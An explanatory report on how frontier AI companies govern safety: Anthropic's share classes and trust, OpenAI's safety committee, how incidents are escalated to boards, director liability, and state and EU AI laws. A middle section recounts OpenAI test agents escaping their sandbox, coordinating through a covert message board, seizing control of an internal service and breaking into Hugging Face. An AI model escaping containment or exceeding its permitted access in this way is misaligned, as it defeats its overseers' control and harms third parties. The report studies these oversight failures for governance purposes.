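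Anthropic's founders vote their Class F share as a group. If no majority of them agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. For example, if the founders were deadlocked over a shareholder proposal that 60% of Class A votes supported, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40 and the proposal would pass. When a majority of the founders agrees, they decide the outcome, and Anthropic warns buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome."

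Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date.

### Who wins a dispute at Anthropic

The trust would probably win a dispute with the founders over control of the board, because it can replace any of its four directors, and those four can outvote the other three. But stopping a release this way would take several steps, because the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Anthropic's filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them with people who would. Those directors would then have to instruct the chief executive to stop the launch, or dismiss him if he refused.

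In the case of the failed filter, with two weeks left, this could work if the trust's directors already shared its concern. If the trustees first had to find four new directors, the model would probably be on sale before they finished. Gioino reported in June that some board decisions at Anthropic needed a supermajority. If dismissing the chief executive was one of them, four votes might not be enough.

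The founders control the outcome of nearly every general shareholder vote. They choose three directors and can defeat any shareholder proposal, including one asking for stricter safety rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic justified this by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be more cautious than ordinary investors, which for now could make a costly delay easier. But public shareholders could do nothing if the founders wanted to launch a dangerous model.

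Employees cannot elect directors with their Class E shares, but they may still matter in a dispute about the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT. If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised in 2023 by threatening to resign. The founders would need their support to overrule the trust. Staff who had seen worrying test results might refuse to give it, although many presumably own stock that would gain from a successful launch.

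Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Other suppliers, including Broadcom and NVIDIA, bought the same kind of stock in November. Zinner notes that suppliers also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. He adds that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But a company that depends on others for chips and data centers has to take their wishes seriously, whatever shares they own. No one can tell from the voting rules whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test this.

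Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, the company's closest equivalent to OpenAI's SSC. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, who both hold seats that the trust fills. Neither Anthropic's safety policy nor any agreement with a state gives the committee power to halt a release.

The founders also keep some influence over appointments. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from a Nasdaq rule that would require an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the company's nominating committee, which receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee. This notice alone does not let the committee veto the choice, but it gives a founder the chance to object before the trustees decide.

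When the founders leave and Class F ends, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors that the trust does not. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so an outside investor could not replace all the shareholders' directors in one year. The trust would keep its majority and would then hold more power in the company than anyone else.

### Whether the trust is powerless

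Critics have long argued that the trust has little power in practice. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* bases this objection on Anthropic's own 2023 statement that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called these provisions a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but it did not give the percentages. If a few large shareholders together held enough votes, they could weaken or end the trust.

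Anthropic's charter seemed to contradict this. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* found that Class T stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers before then. Loops read the later charter in much the same way and suggested how both accounts could be true. The charter protects the Class T stock, but a separate agreement governs the trust that owns it, so shareholders might be able to use that agreement to dissolve the trust without changing the charter. In early October neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops thought the voting agreement might also limit whom the trust could appoint.

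Anthropic's S-1 states that the trust can elect and remove a majority of directors, that the founders' new share does not reduce this power, and that the power does not expire. Investors can sue Anthropic if the S-1 misleads them, so it is no longer reasonable to call the trust powerless over ordinary appointments. On Mowshowitz's reading, however, the override still exists, and the founders and employees can use it together.

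Fried thinks an override makes the arrangement workable. When Gioino interviewed him in June, before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried expected the trustees to back off if investors strongly disliked their plans, so they could push the company in a certain direction but not go too far. This would guard against a repeat of 2023, but it would also weaken the trust when it is most needed, when a release is dangerous and nearly everyone with money in the company wants it to go ahead.

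A high threshold might be a fair compromise, mainly because directors can stop a launch in an afternoon, while thousands of employees or shareholders need time to organise a vote. The trust's directors could therefore hold back a model and explain their reasons before anyone overruled them. Fried points out that nobody has tested the arrangement under pressure.

How well the trust works also depends on who serves on it. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own colleagues and successors. When Anthropic filed its S-1, the trust had four members and a vacancy. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the five original trustees still serving. The others are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard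 physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing sensible directors, but Anthropic's policy also asks the trustees to approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role, and for that they need someone who can tell when the technical case is weak.

### Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft

Founder control is common in technology companies, but a trust or nonprofit that can outvote the founders is very rare. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years.

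At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes. The directors could legally order him to delay a model or dismiss him, but he could then replace them, so a director who objected to a release would have to persuade him. At Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes, also through special shares. Neither is chief executive, so if they supported the board, it could overrule a manager who wanted to launch a risky model.

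Microsoft has an ordinary corporate structure, in which each share has one vote, no shareholder comes close to a majority, and shareholders elect the whole board every year. Its directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive without fearing that he will vote them out. But they answer to investors, and no director is there to represent the public. If they gave up a lot of revenue for safety, they would have to defend that choice at the next election.

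Shareholders at these companies have tried to influence AI oversight through proposals at annual meetings. In December 2023 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft to report on the risks of misinformation produced with AI, and about a fifth of the votes supported the proposal. Similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet failed in 2024 with slightly less support, and the founders of those two companies could have defeated them even if every other shareholder had voted in favor. All three proposals asked only for a report. Shareholders could not have stopped a particular release, because they vote once a year and most would learn about the model when it went on sale.

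## How risks and incidents are reported to directors

Directors do not run tests or watch for alerts, so they hear about urgent problems only when someone lower in the company decides to tell them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees can replace a majority of the board, but neither group can respond to a failed test or security breach it hasn't heard about.

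### Briefings before a release

When OpenAI's leaders brief the SSC on a major release, they usually want the launch to go ahead. They also choose which results to present and how to word them.

The people who prepare reports for directors could mislead the committee without writing anything false. In the example of the failed filter, attackers got a usable answer about one time in twenty. A manager might report that the filter stopped 95% of attacks, and whoever prepares the directors' slide might then write that the filter was performing well, with further improvements planned. A director who saw only the slide would have no reason to ask about the attacks that succeeded.

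The simplest protection is to give directors the staff's original test reports along with the summary, and to let them question the people who ran the tests without the chief executive in the room. Kolter's testimony suggests the SSC looks beyond the summary, since it has delayed models by asking for more data. But a briefing tied to a release will not cover a model the company does not plan to release.

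### Periodic risk assessments

Anthropic's Risk Reports can cover some of these internal models, and because the reports follow a schedule, nobody has to finish one in the last days before a launch. The chief executive and the RSO could still ask for softer wording before they approve a report. This is harder because directors and trustees receive colleagues' criticism of the draft, and Anthropic promises to share the unredacted final report with at least 200 employees. Some of them would probably know if the report left out an alarming result.

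The main weakness of a periodic report is that it goes out of date. Anthropic's report can describe its models as they stood 30 days before publication, and the next report may not appear for another six months. Unless somebody briefs them in the meantime, directors could be relying on seven-month-old information.

### Incident escalation

Between reports, directors depend on escalation, which means passing a problem to people with more authority. The first account of an incident usually comes from whoever is on duty, who has to write it quickly and with incomplete information. That person also assigns the incident a category, which largely determines who reads about it. For example, an incident categorized as a security problem goes to security engineers, who will ask how to fix the vulnerability but may not ask why a model was looking for one.

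Any manager who handles an incident report on its way to the board can decide that the matter is closed. Small incidents are especially easy to miss when different teams handle them, because none looks serious enough to report on its own. But directors would soon stop reading if they were told about every alert. A company therefore needs written reporting triggers that leave little to judgment. For example, staff might have to tell the board's safety committee whenever a model gets past a barrier intended to contain it, even if it does no damage.

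### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement known as the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version in 2020.

- The people who do the work manage its risks from day to day. At an AI company, these are the researchers and engineers who train, test and release models.
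- Specialists in risk, security and compliance set rules for them and check their work. These specialists still answer to management.
- Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, which ideally also decides who leads the audit team and how much it can spend.

OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fit the three lines model. Members of OpenAI's SAG may be judging work from their own departments, and Anthropic's RSO shares responsibility for the release decisions that most need checking. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but doesn't specify who conducts them or whether directors see the results. Under the model, auditors would conduct these reviews and report directly to the board.

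In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that internal auditors could find procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He wrote that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that AI developers did not seem to follow established good practice in managing risk. He accepted that an internal audit team might not be enough, but thought it was an obvious first step.

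Cost is a weak objection to a small audit team at companies of this size. The team's salaries would be minor next to the cost of developing a leading model, although auditors also take up engineers' time. The shortage of expertise is a more serious problem. Few people can tell whether testers have got a model to show its full ability, and many of them already work for the teams that an auditor would have to check.

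Auditors could still do a lot without repeating the science. They could pick thirty alerts from the past quarter and find out who read each one, who decided how to respond, and whether anyone checked that the fix worked. That takes access and persistence more than knowledge of virology. But audits examine past events, so they are better at finding a broken escalation process than at stopping an incident already under way.

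### Staff reports and whistleblowing

An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a problem can try to bypass them. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously or under their own names. It promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, correct any breach it confirms, and protect whoever reported it from retaliation. It must update the board quarterly on these reports, including those it could not substantiate.

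Including unsubstantiated reports is a good rule, because managers who investigate their own company may be too quick to dismiss a complaint. They can still dismiss it, but they have to tell directors about it. However, Anthropic does not specify who writes the quarterly update or how detailed it must be, so a sentence such as "four reports, none substantiated" might be enough. The process also covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who saw a model do something alarming that broke no written rule might not think to use it.

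Some employees will take their concerns outside the company, to a regulator, a journalist or the public. Anthropic promises not to impose contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Directors can learn of a problem through outside disclosure when every internal channel has failed, but this often happens after the harm, and employees may risk their careers by speaking out.

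### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test ran in an isolated environment, and OpenAI turned off some safeguards, as is usual in capability tests. AI agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks on their own, escaped the environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release briefing would not have brought it to the SSC's attention.

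*Not For Private Gain* reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They copied private code and obtained some of Hugging Face's internal credentials. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data, according to the company's technical report of 26 August, which is also the source for this timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
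|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should be working separately start leaving messages for one another on an internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI observes an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cyberattack test and to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test does not have to stop |
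| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the internal service. Responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | After making repairs, OpenAI resumes its cyberattack tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
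| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its models to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. But its responders had found the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI has not explained whether this information never reached the leaders or reached them in a form that hid its importance.

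The responders' decision on 27 June is understandable, because a test of cyberattack skills is bound to produce activity that looks like an attack, and an alert could seem to show that the test was working. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue. It later saw the incident as a result of misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their task by methods their developers did not want. If staff had the earlier view in early July, it would have seemed reasonable to stop after repairing the service.

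The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after finding that its test environment had lost control of an important service, and its incident leaders did not know what the agents had been doing for weeks.

OpenAI's two accounts of these events also show how a summary can soften bad news. OpenAI left the 27 June alert out of the timeline in its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so someone who read only that version would not learn that staff had investigated the activity and let the test continue. The post did contain a clearer admission than the technical report published the same day. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post it wrote that they "should have".

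### What critics add to OpenAI's account

Not For Private Gain argues that the details OpenAI gave strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz calls it "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure", though he gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing its role quickly once it knew. Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, but it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

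The most damaging claim came from the New York Times, which reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (excerpted in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers said that no new security measures followed.

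The workers spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen the messages, and OpenAI's findings support the substance of the warning. The company already had an AI system that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. If the newspaper's account is right, the warning reached people who could have taken it to the board and who had a launch date to meet.

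### When the Safety and Security Committee learned of it

OpenAI has not published the date it first told the SSC about any of these events. In its disclosure of 21 July, which it later updated, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their impact. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that by 24 July OpenAI was also saying the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. The technical report describes regular updates to executive leadership during the response, but only a general oversight role for the SSC.

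The SSC was therefore involved within days of OpenAI's discovery. It is not known whether the committee knew anything in May, June or early July. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it informed the committee of the earlier problems and what the committee did in response. Directors seem unlikely to have understood the danger before 19 July, since the leaders handling the outage did not.

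An earlier report might have made a difference, even though the SSC's members work part-time. On 5 July, a director without technical knowledge could have asked whether anything like this had happened before, who else had noticed it, and why it was safe to start again. Somebody would then have had to ask other teams, and might have learned of the observation from May.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with access to tools, if they are at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. The system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

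Under this rule, responders need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. They can also apply the rule quickly enough to make a difference, and it does not depend on a committee. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

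The company is also adding rules on misalignment to its incident plan. They will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart. These rules address most of what went wrong between May and July. However, OpenAI's description of them did not give a level of severity at which somebody must tell the SSC, so a serious warning could still reach every relevant team without reaching the directors.

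On 16 September OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it tracks, investigates and discloses such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Directors can use public disclosures to check their briefings. If they read about an incident on the company's website before they hear of it in a meeting, they know internal reporting has failed.

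A reporting process works only if people are willing to use it, and OpenAI may have made them less willing. Around the start of October, it dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

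OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. The third employee, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Neither outsiders nor other employees know whose account is right, and in a joint letter the three warned that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. The SSC could look into this without taking sides by asking for the evidence behind the dismissals and finding out whether staff had made fewer reports since.

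### What a useful board report contains

A good report gives directors enough information to disagree with management. The table applies this standard to the failed filter, using some invented details, and compares the result with what Anthropic's policy requires in a Risk Report or its accompanying papers.

| What directors need | Example from the failed filter | What Anthropic requires |
|---|---|---|
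| Test results with their uncertainty | Attackers succeeded in 20 of 400 attempts | Results for each model covered, but no specific rule on uncertainty |
| Known gaps | Nobody tested the filter in languages other than English | Colleagues' comments on the draft, which focus on weak methods and missing evidence |
| Dissenting views | One biologist thinks that even the wider filter is unsafe | The same internal comments, which go to the board and the LTBT |
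| Near misses | Monitoring caught a dangerous answer before the user could act on it | No specific rule, though the report must include anything material to the risk analysis |
| Exceptions granted | Managers let several hundred employees use the model before its filter had passed | Noteworthy departures from the protections in the previous report, including temporary ones |

Uncertainty matters because an attack success rate shown on a slide as "one in twenty" can rest on very different evidence. If attackers succeeded once in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. If they succeeded 20 times in 400 attempts, the range narrows to roughly 3% to 8%. Both ranges assume that the attempts were independent, but real attackers learn from each success and share what works.

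Anthropic's reporting requirements are strongest on past decisions. If the company starts using certain powerful models internally between two Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Managers therefore have to evaluate their own earlier judgment for the board. The company must also report any safety goals it missed and acknowledge when it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

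Near misses are the main gap in reporting to directors. Airlines collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May was a near miss. It had done no known damage outside the company and may not have broken any rule in the safety framework, so it might not have appeared on a list of harmful incidents or a list of breaches. The attack on Hugging Face began more than six weeks later, and a quarterly report could still have arrived after that. Directors therefore need to be told immediately when a model gets past its containment.

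## What the law requires of directors and companies

Delaware law requires directors to set up a way of hearing about serious risks, so a court may not excuse directors who never heard that a model had escaped containment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, so Delaware's rules do not bind its board.

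### Decisions that courts leave to directors

When a shareholder challenges a board's decision, Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. Unless the shareholder overcomes this presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise, even if it turned out badly. The rule exists because judges have little experience of running companies, and because directors who could lose their savings over an honest mistake would take too few risks.

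In the case of the failed filter, the rule would protect a board that studied the test results, whether it then delayed the launch by six weeks or launched with the wider filter. Directors can lose this protection if they have a conflict of interest or barely look at the evidence. Even then, careless directors seldom pay, because Delaware lets companies exempt them from damages for carelessness and most large companies do. Companies cannot exempt directors who acted disloyally or in bad faith.

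The business judgment rule covers decisions. When a board makes no decision about a problem because it never learned of it, Delaware courts judge that failure under the duty of oversight.

### How the duty of oversight developed

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 a Delaware judge approved a modest settlement and said directors must make a good-faith effort to set up what Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* describes as a reasonable board-level monitoring and reporting system. He also warned that the claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

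Delaware's Supreme Court adopted directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and deliberately ignore its warnings. The court classed both as disloyalty, so a company cannot exempt its directors from paying damages for them. The bank's directors won because the bank had a reasonable compliance system, even though it had failed.

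For years, shareholders lost almost every suit that accused directors of failing to oversee their company. Then in 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Tests had found listeria in the company's plants long before the outbreak, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of it. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors go ahead. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that following ordinary food regulations did not amount to oversight by the board.

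The 2021 Boeing ruling applied this reasoning to aircraft safety. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the shareholders to pursue both kinds of claim: that the board had no system for overseeing safety, and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

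In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court ruled that executives also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. An executive who deliberately kept a serious safety warning from the board could therefore face a separate claim.

### What a plaintiff has to show

A shareholder who brings an oversight claim sues on the company's behalf, and any money recovered normally goes to the company, not to people injured by a dangerous model. There is also little to recover unless the company has already suffered a loss, so an oversight claim is not a practical way for a shareholder to stop a risky launch.

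The shareholder must first persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. This usually means giving specific facts that suggest most of the directors acted in bad faith, before the shareholder can question any witnesses. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records beforehand, and the Blue Bell and Boeing plaintiffs relied on such records. Since 2025 that right has mostly covered formal documents such as board minutes and papers, and emails much less often.

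Board reports that help directors question managers can become evidence against the directors. A report that describes a failed test and a biologist's objection shows that the reporting system works, but it also proves that the directors knew about both. A lawyer who recommended a thinner report for this reason would be giving poor advice, because the courts in both *Marchand* and the Boeing case inferred from missing records that no oversight had taken place.

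Most suits over poor board oversight fail because shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than incompetence. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in software from SolarWinds, which sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity from its committees for more than two years. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022 because the committees existed, even if they had worked badly, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law.

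### Whether AI safety is central to an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from their models, much as Blue Bell did from ice cream. Both have said publicly that a model could help cause a catastrophe, and both have a legal purpose that concerns the safe development of AI. A judge would probably treat severe risks from their models as mission critical. *Marchand* is less directly useful against Alphabet's directors, who must attend to many other risks besides AI safety.

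Some lawyers would go much further. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors already risk liability if their companies deploy self-improving AI. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) calls any decision to build or deploy AI "a Caremark event", even when an ordinary company only buys someone else's tool. The second claim seems too broad. A furniture maker that buys a chatbot has not made AI safety central to its business, and *SolarWinds* shows how much poor oversight a court will tolerate even from a software company.

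Directors can meet the duty without becoming engineers. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they can rely on experts in good faith but must check from time to time that this reliance is still reasonable. The article is about boards that use AI to watch for risks, as OpenAI's directors now do. They would be relying blindly on the company's automated monitoring of its models if they accepted it without ever asking what it had missed.

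OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be a good defence to a claim that the company had no board-level oversight system, but a claim that the directors ignored warnings is more dangerous. After the Hugging Face attack, they cannot say they did not know that a model might escape a test and break into another company. If a similar attack happened and they had done little since the first, a plaintiff would compare it to Boeing's second crash.

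### How a public benefit corporation balances interests

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can pay for safety if they believe it will benefit the company and its shareholders in the long run. They do not have to weigh harm to everyone else. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that the directors should consider damage to the wider economy, in which most shareholders also invest.

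The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) such as Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the public's, but the statute does not specify how much weight to give each. They satisfy the statute if their decision is informed, they have no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Fairly small investment funds have therefore been able to sue Anthropic since its share sale in November 2026. OpenAI was not yet listed, so its shareholders needed the full 2%, which was worth $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation investors gave it in October 2025.

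The balancing rule permits costly safety measures much more than it compels them. In the case of the failed filter, directors could reasonably delay the launch to protect the public, or launch with the wider filter because researchers needed the model. Either choice would probably pass the test. The people at risk from a biological attack could not sue over either one, because the statute gives them no claim against the directors. Shareholders could sue, but they have a financial reason to complain about too much caution rather than too little. A charity that bought $2 million of Anthropic stock might sue over too little caution, but it would struggle to win damages, because failing to balance the interests is not by itself disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says so.

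OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule for safety decisions, because of the company's agreements with two attorneys general.

### State laws on AI developers

Delaware law applies to companies of every kind and does not mention AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the largest models. The main duties in these laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

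California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for carrying it out, and how the company reviews test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. SB 53 does not require a board committee, a safety officer or a director's approval, so a company whose chief executive decides everything could comply by describing that arrangement accurately.

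The rules on honesty may affect managers more. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. If the company in the example launched with the failed filter and announced that it had met every requirement of its framework, the announcement could itself break the law. Directors therefore have reason to ask what evidence supports such a statement before the company publishes it.

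SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not automatically qualify, so a board should not rely on the legal definition to decide which incidents it reviews.

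Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anthropic's promise of quarterly updates to its board is therefore close to a legal minimum.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and has no comparable whistleblower protections (DLA Piper, 2026).

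Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers governance in the most detail. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, including by following their own frameworks. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to examine the company's internal controls and whether it has given senior staff enough power to carry out the framework. At Anthropic, the auditor might ask whether the Responsible Scaling Officer could refuse the chief executive in practice.

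Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that companies prepare with measures such as board-level oversight of catastrophic risk and written escalation procedures. The law requires neither, but an auditor would find it hard to assess a company favorably without at least one of them, and the company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. If Congress passes an equivalent federal law, Illinois may accept compliance with that law instead.

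### What the EU Code asks of the board

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

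The Code is more specific than the state laws about who must do what. A company has to assign responsibility for four tasks:

- overseeing systemic risk, which belongs to a supervisory board or another suitably independent body
- managing each risk, which belongs to named managers
- supporting and monitoring those managers
- checking that the whole process works and reporting on this to the overseers, for example through internal audit

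This closely resembles the three lines model, with the board added. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A director could cite this rule if the safety team could not get the computers it needed for its tests. No American state has an equivalent rule.

OpenAI assigns the oversight role to its Irish subsidiary's board, which is legally appropriate but far from the people who run the tests. The public version of OpenAI's compliance document does not identify who performs the other three tasks or what resources they have, but it is only a summary, and regulators may have seen more.

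### How large the fines are

| Law | In force from | Deadline for serious incidents | Yearly outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit rules from 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
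| EU AI Act and Code | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. The largest, $3 million, is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Alphabet, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025, brings in that much about every four minutes. A company could be fined for several violations at once, but even ten fines would probably cost it less than a six-week delay to a major model. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A European fine could be large even for Alphabet, since 3% of its revenue would be about $12 billion.

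Only each state's attorney general can seek these fines in the three states. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their laws. California has no express bar, according to Wilson Sonsini, and it lets employees sue over retaliation.

Directors still cannot choose to break the law and accept a $3 million fine so that the company can launch on time. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly let their company break the law act in bad faith, even if breaking it is profitable. The judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in a 2011 case about a coal company whose mine had exploded and killed 29 people.

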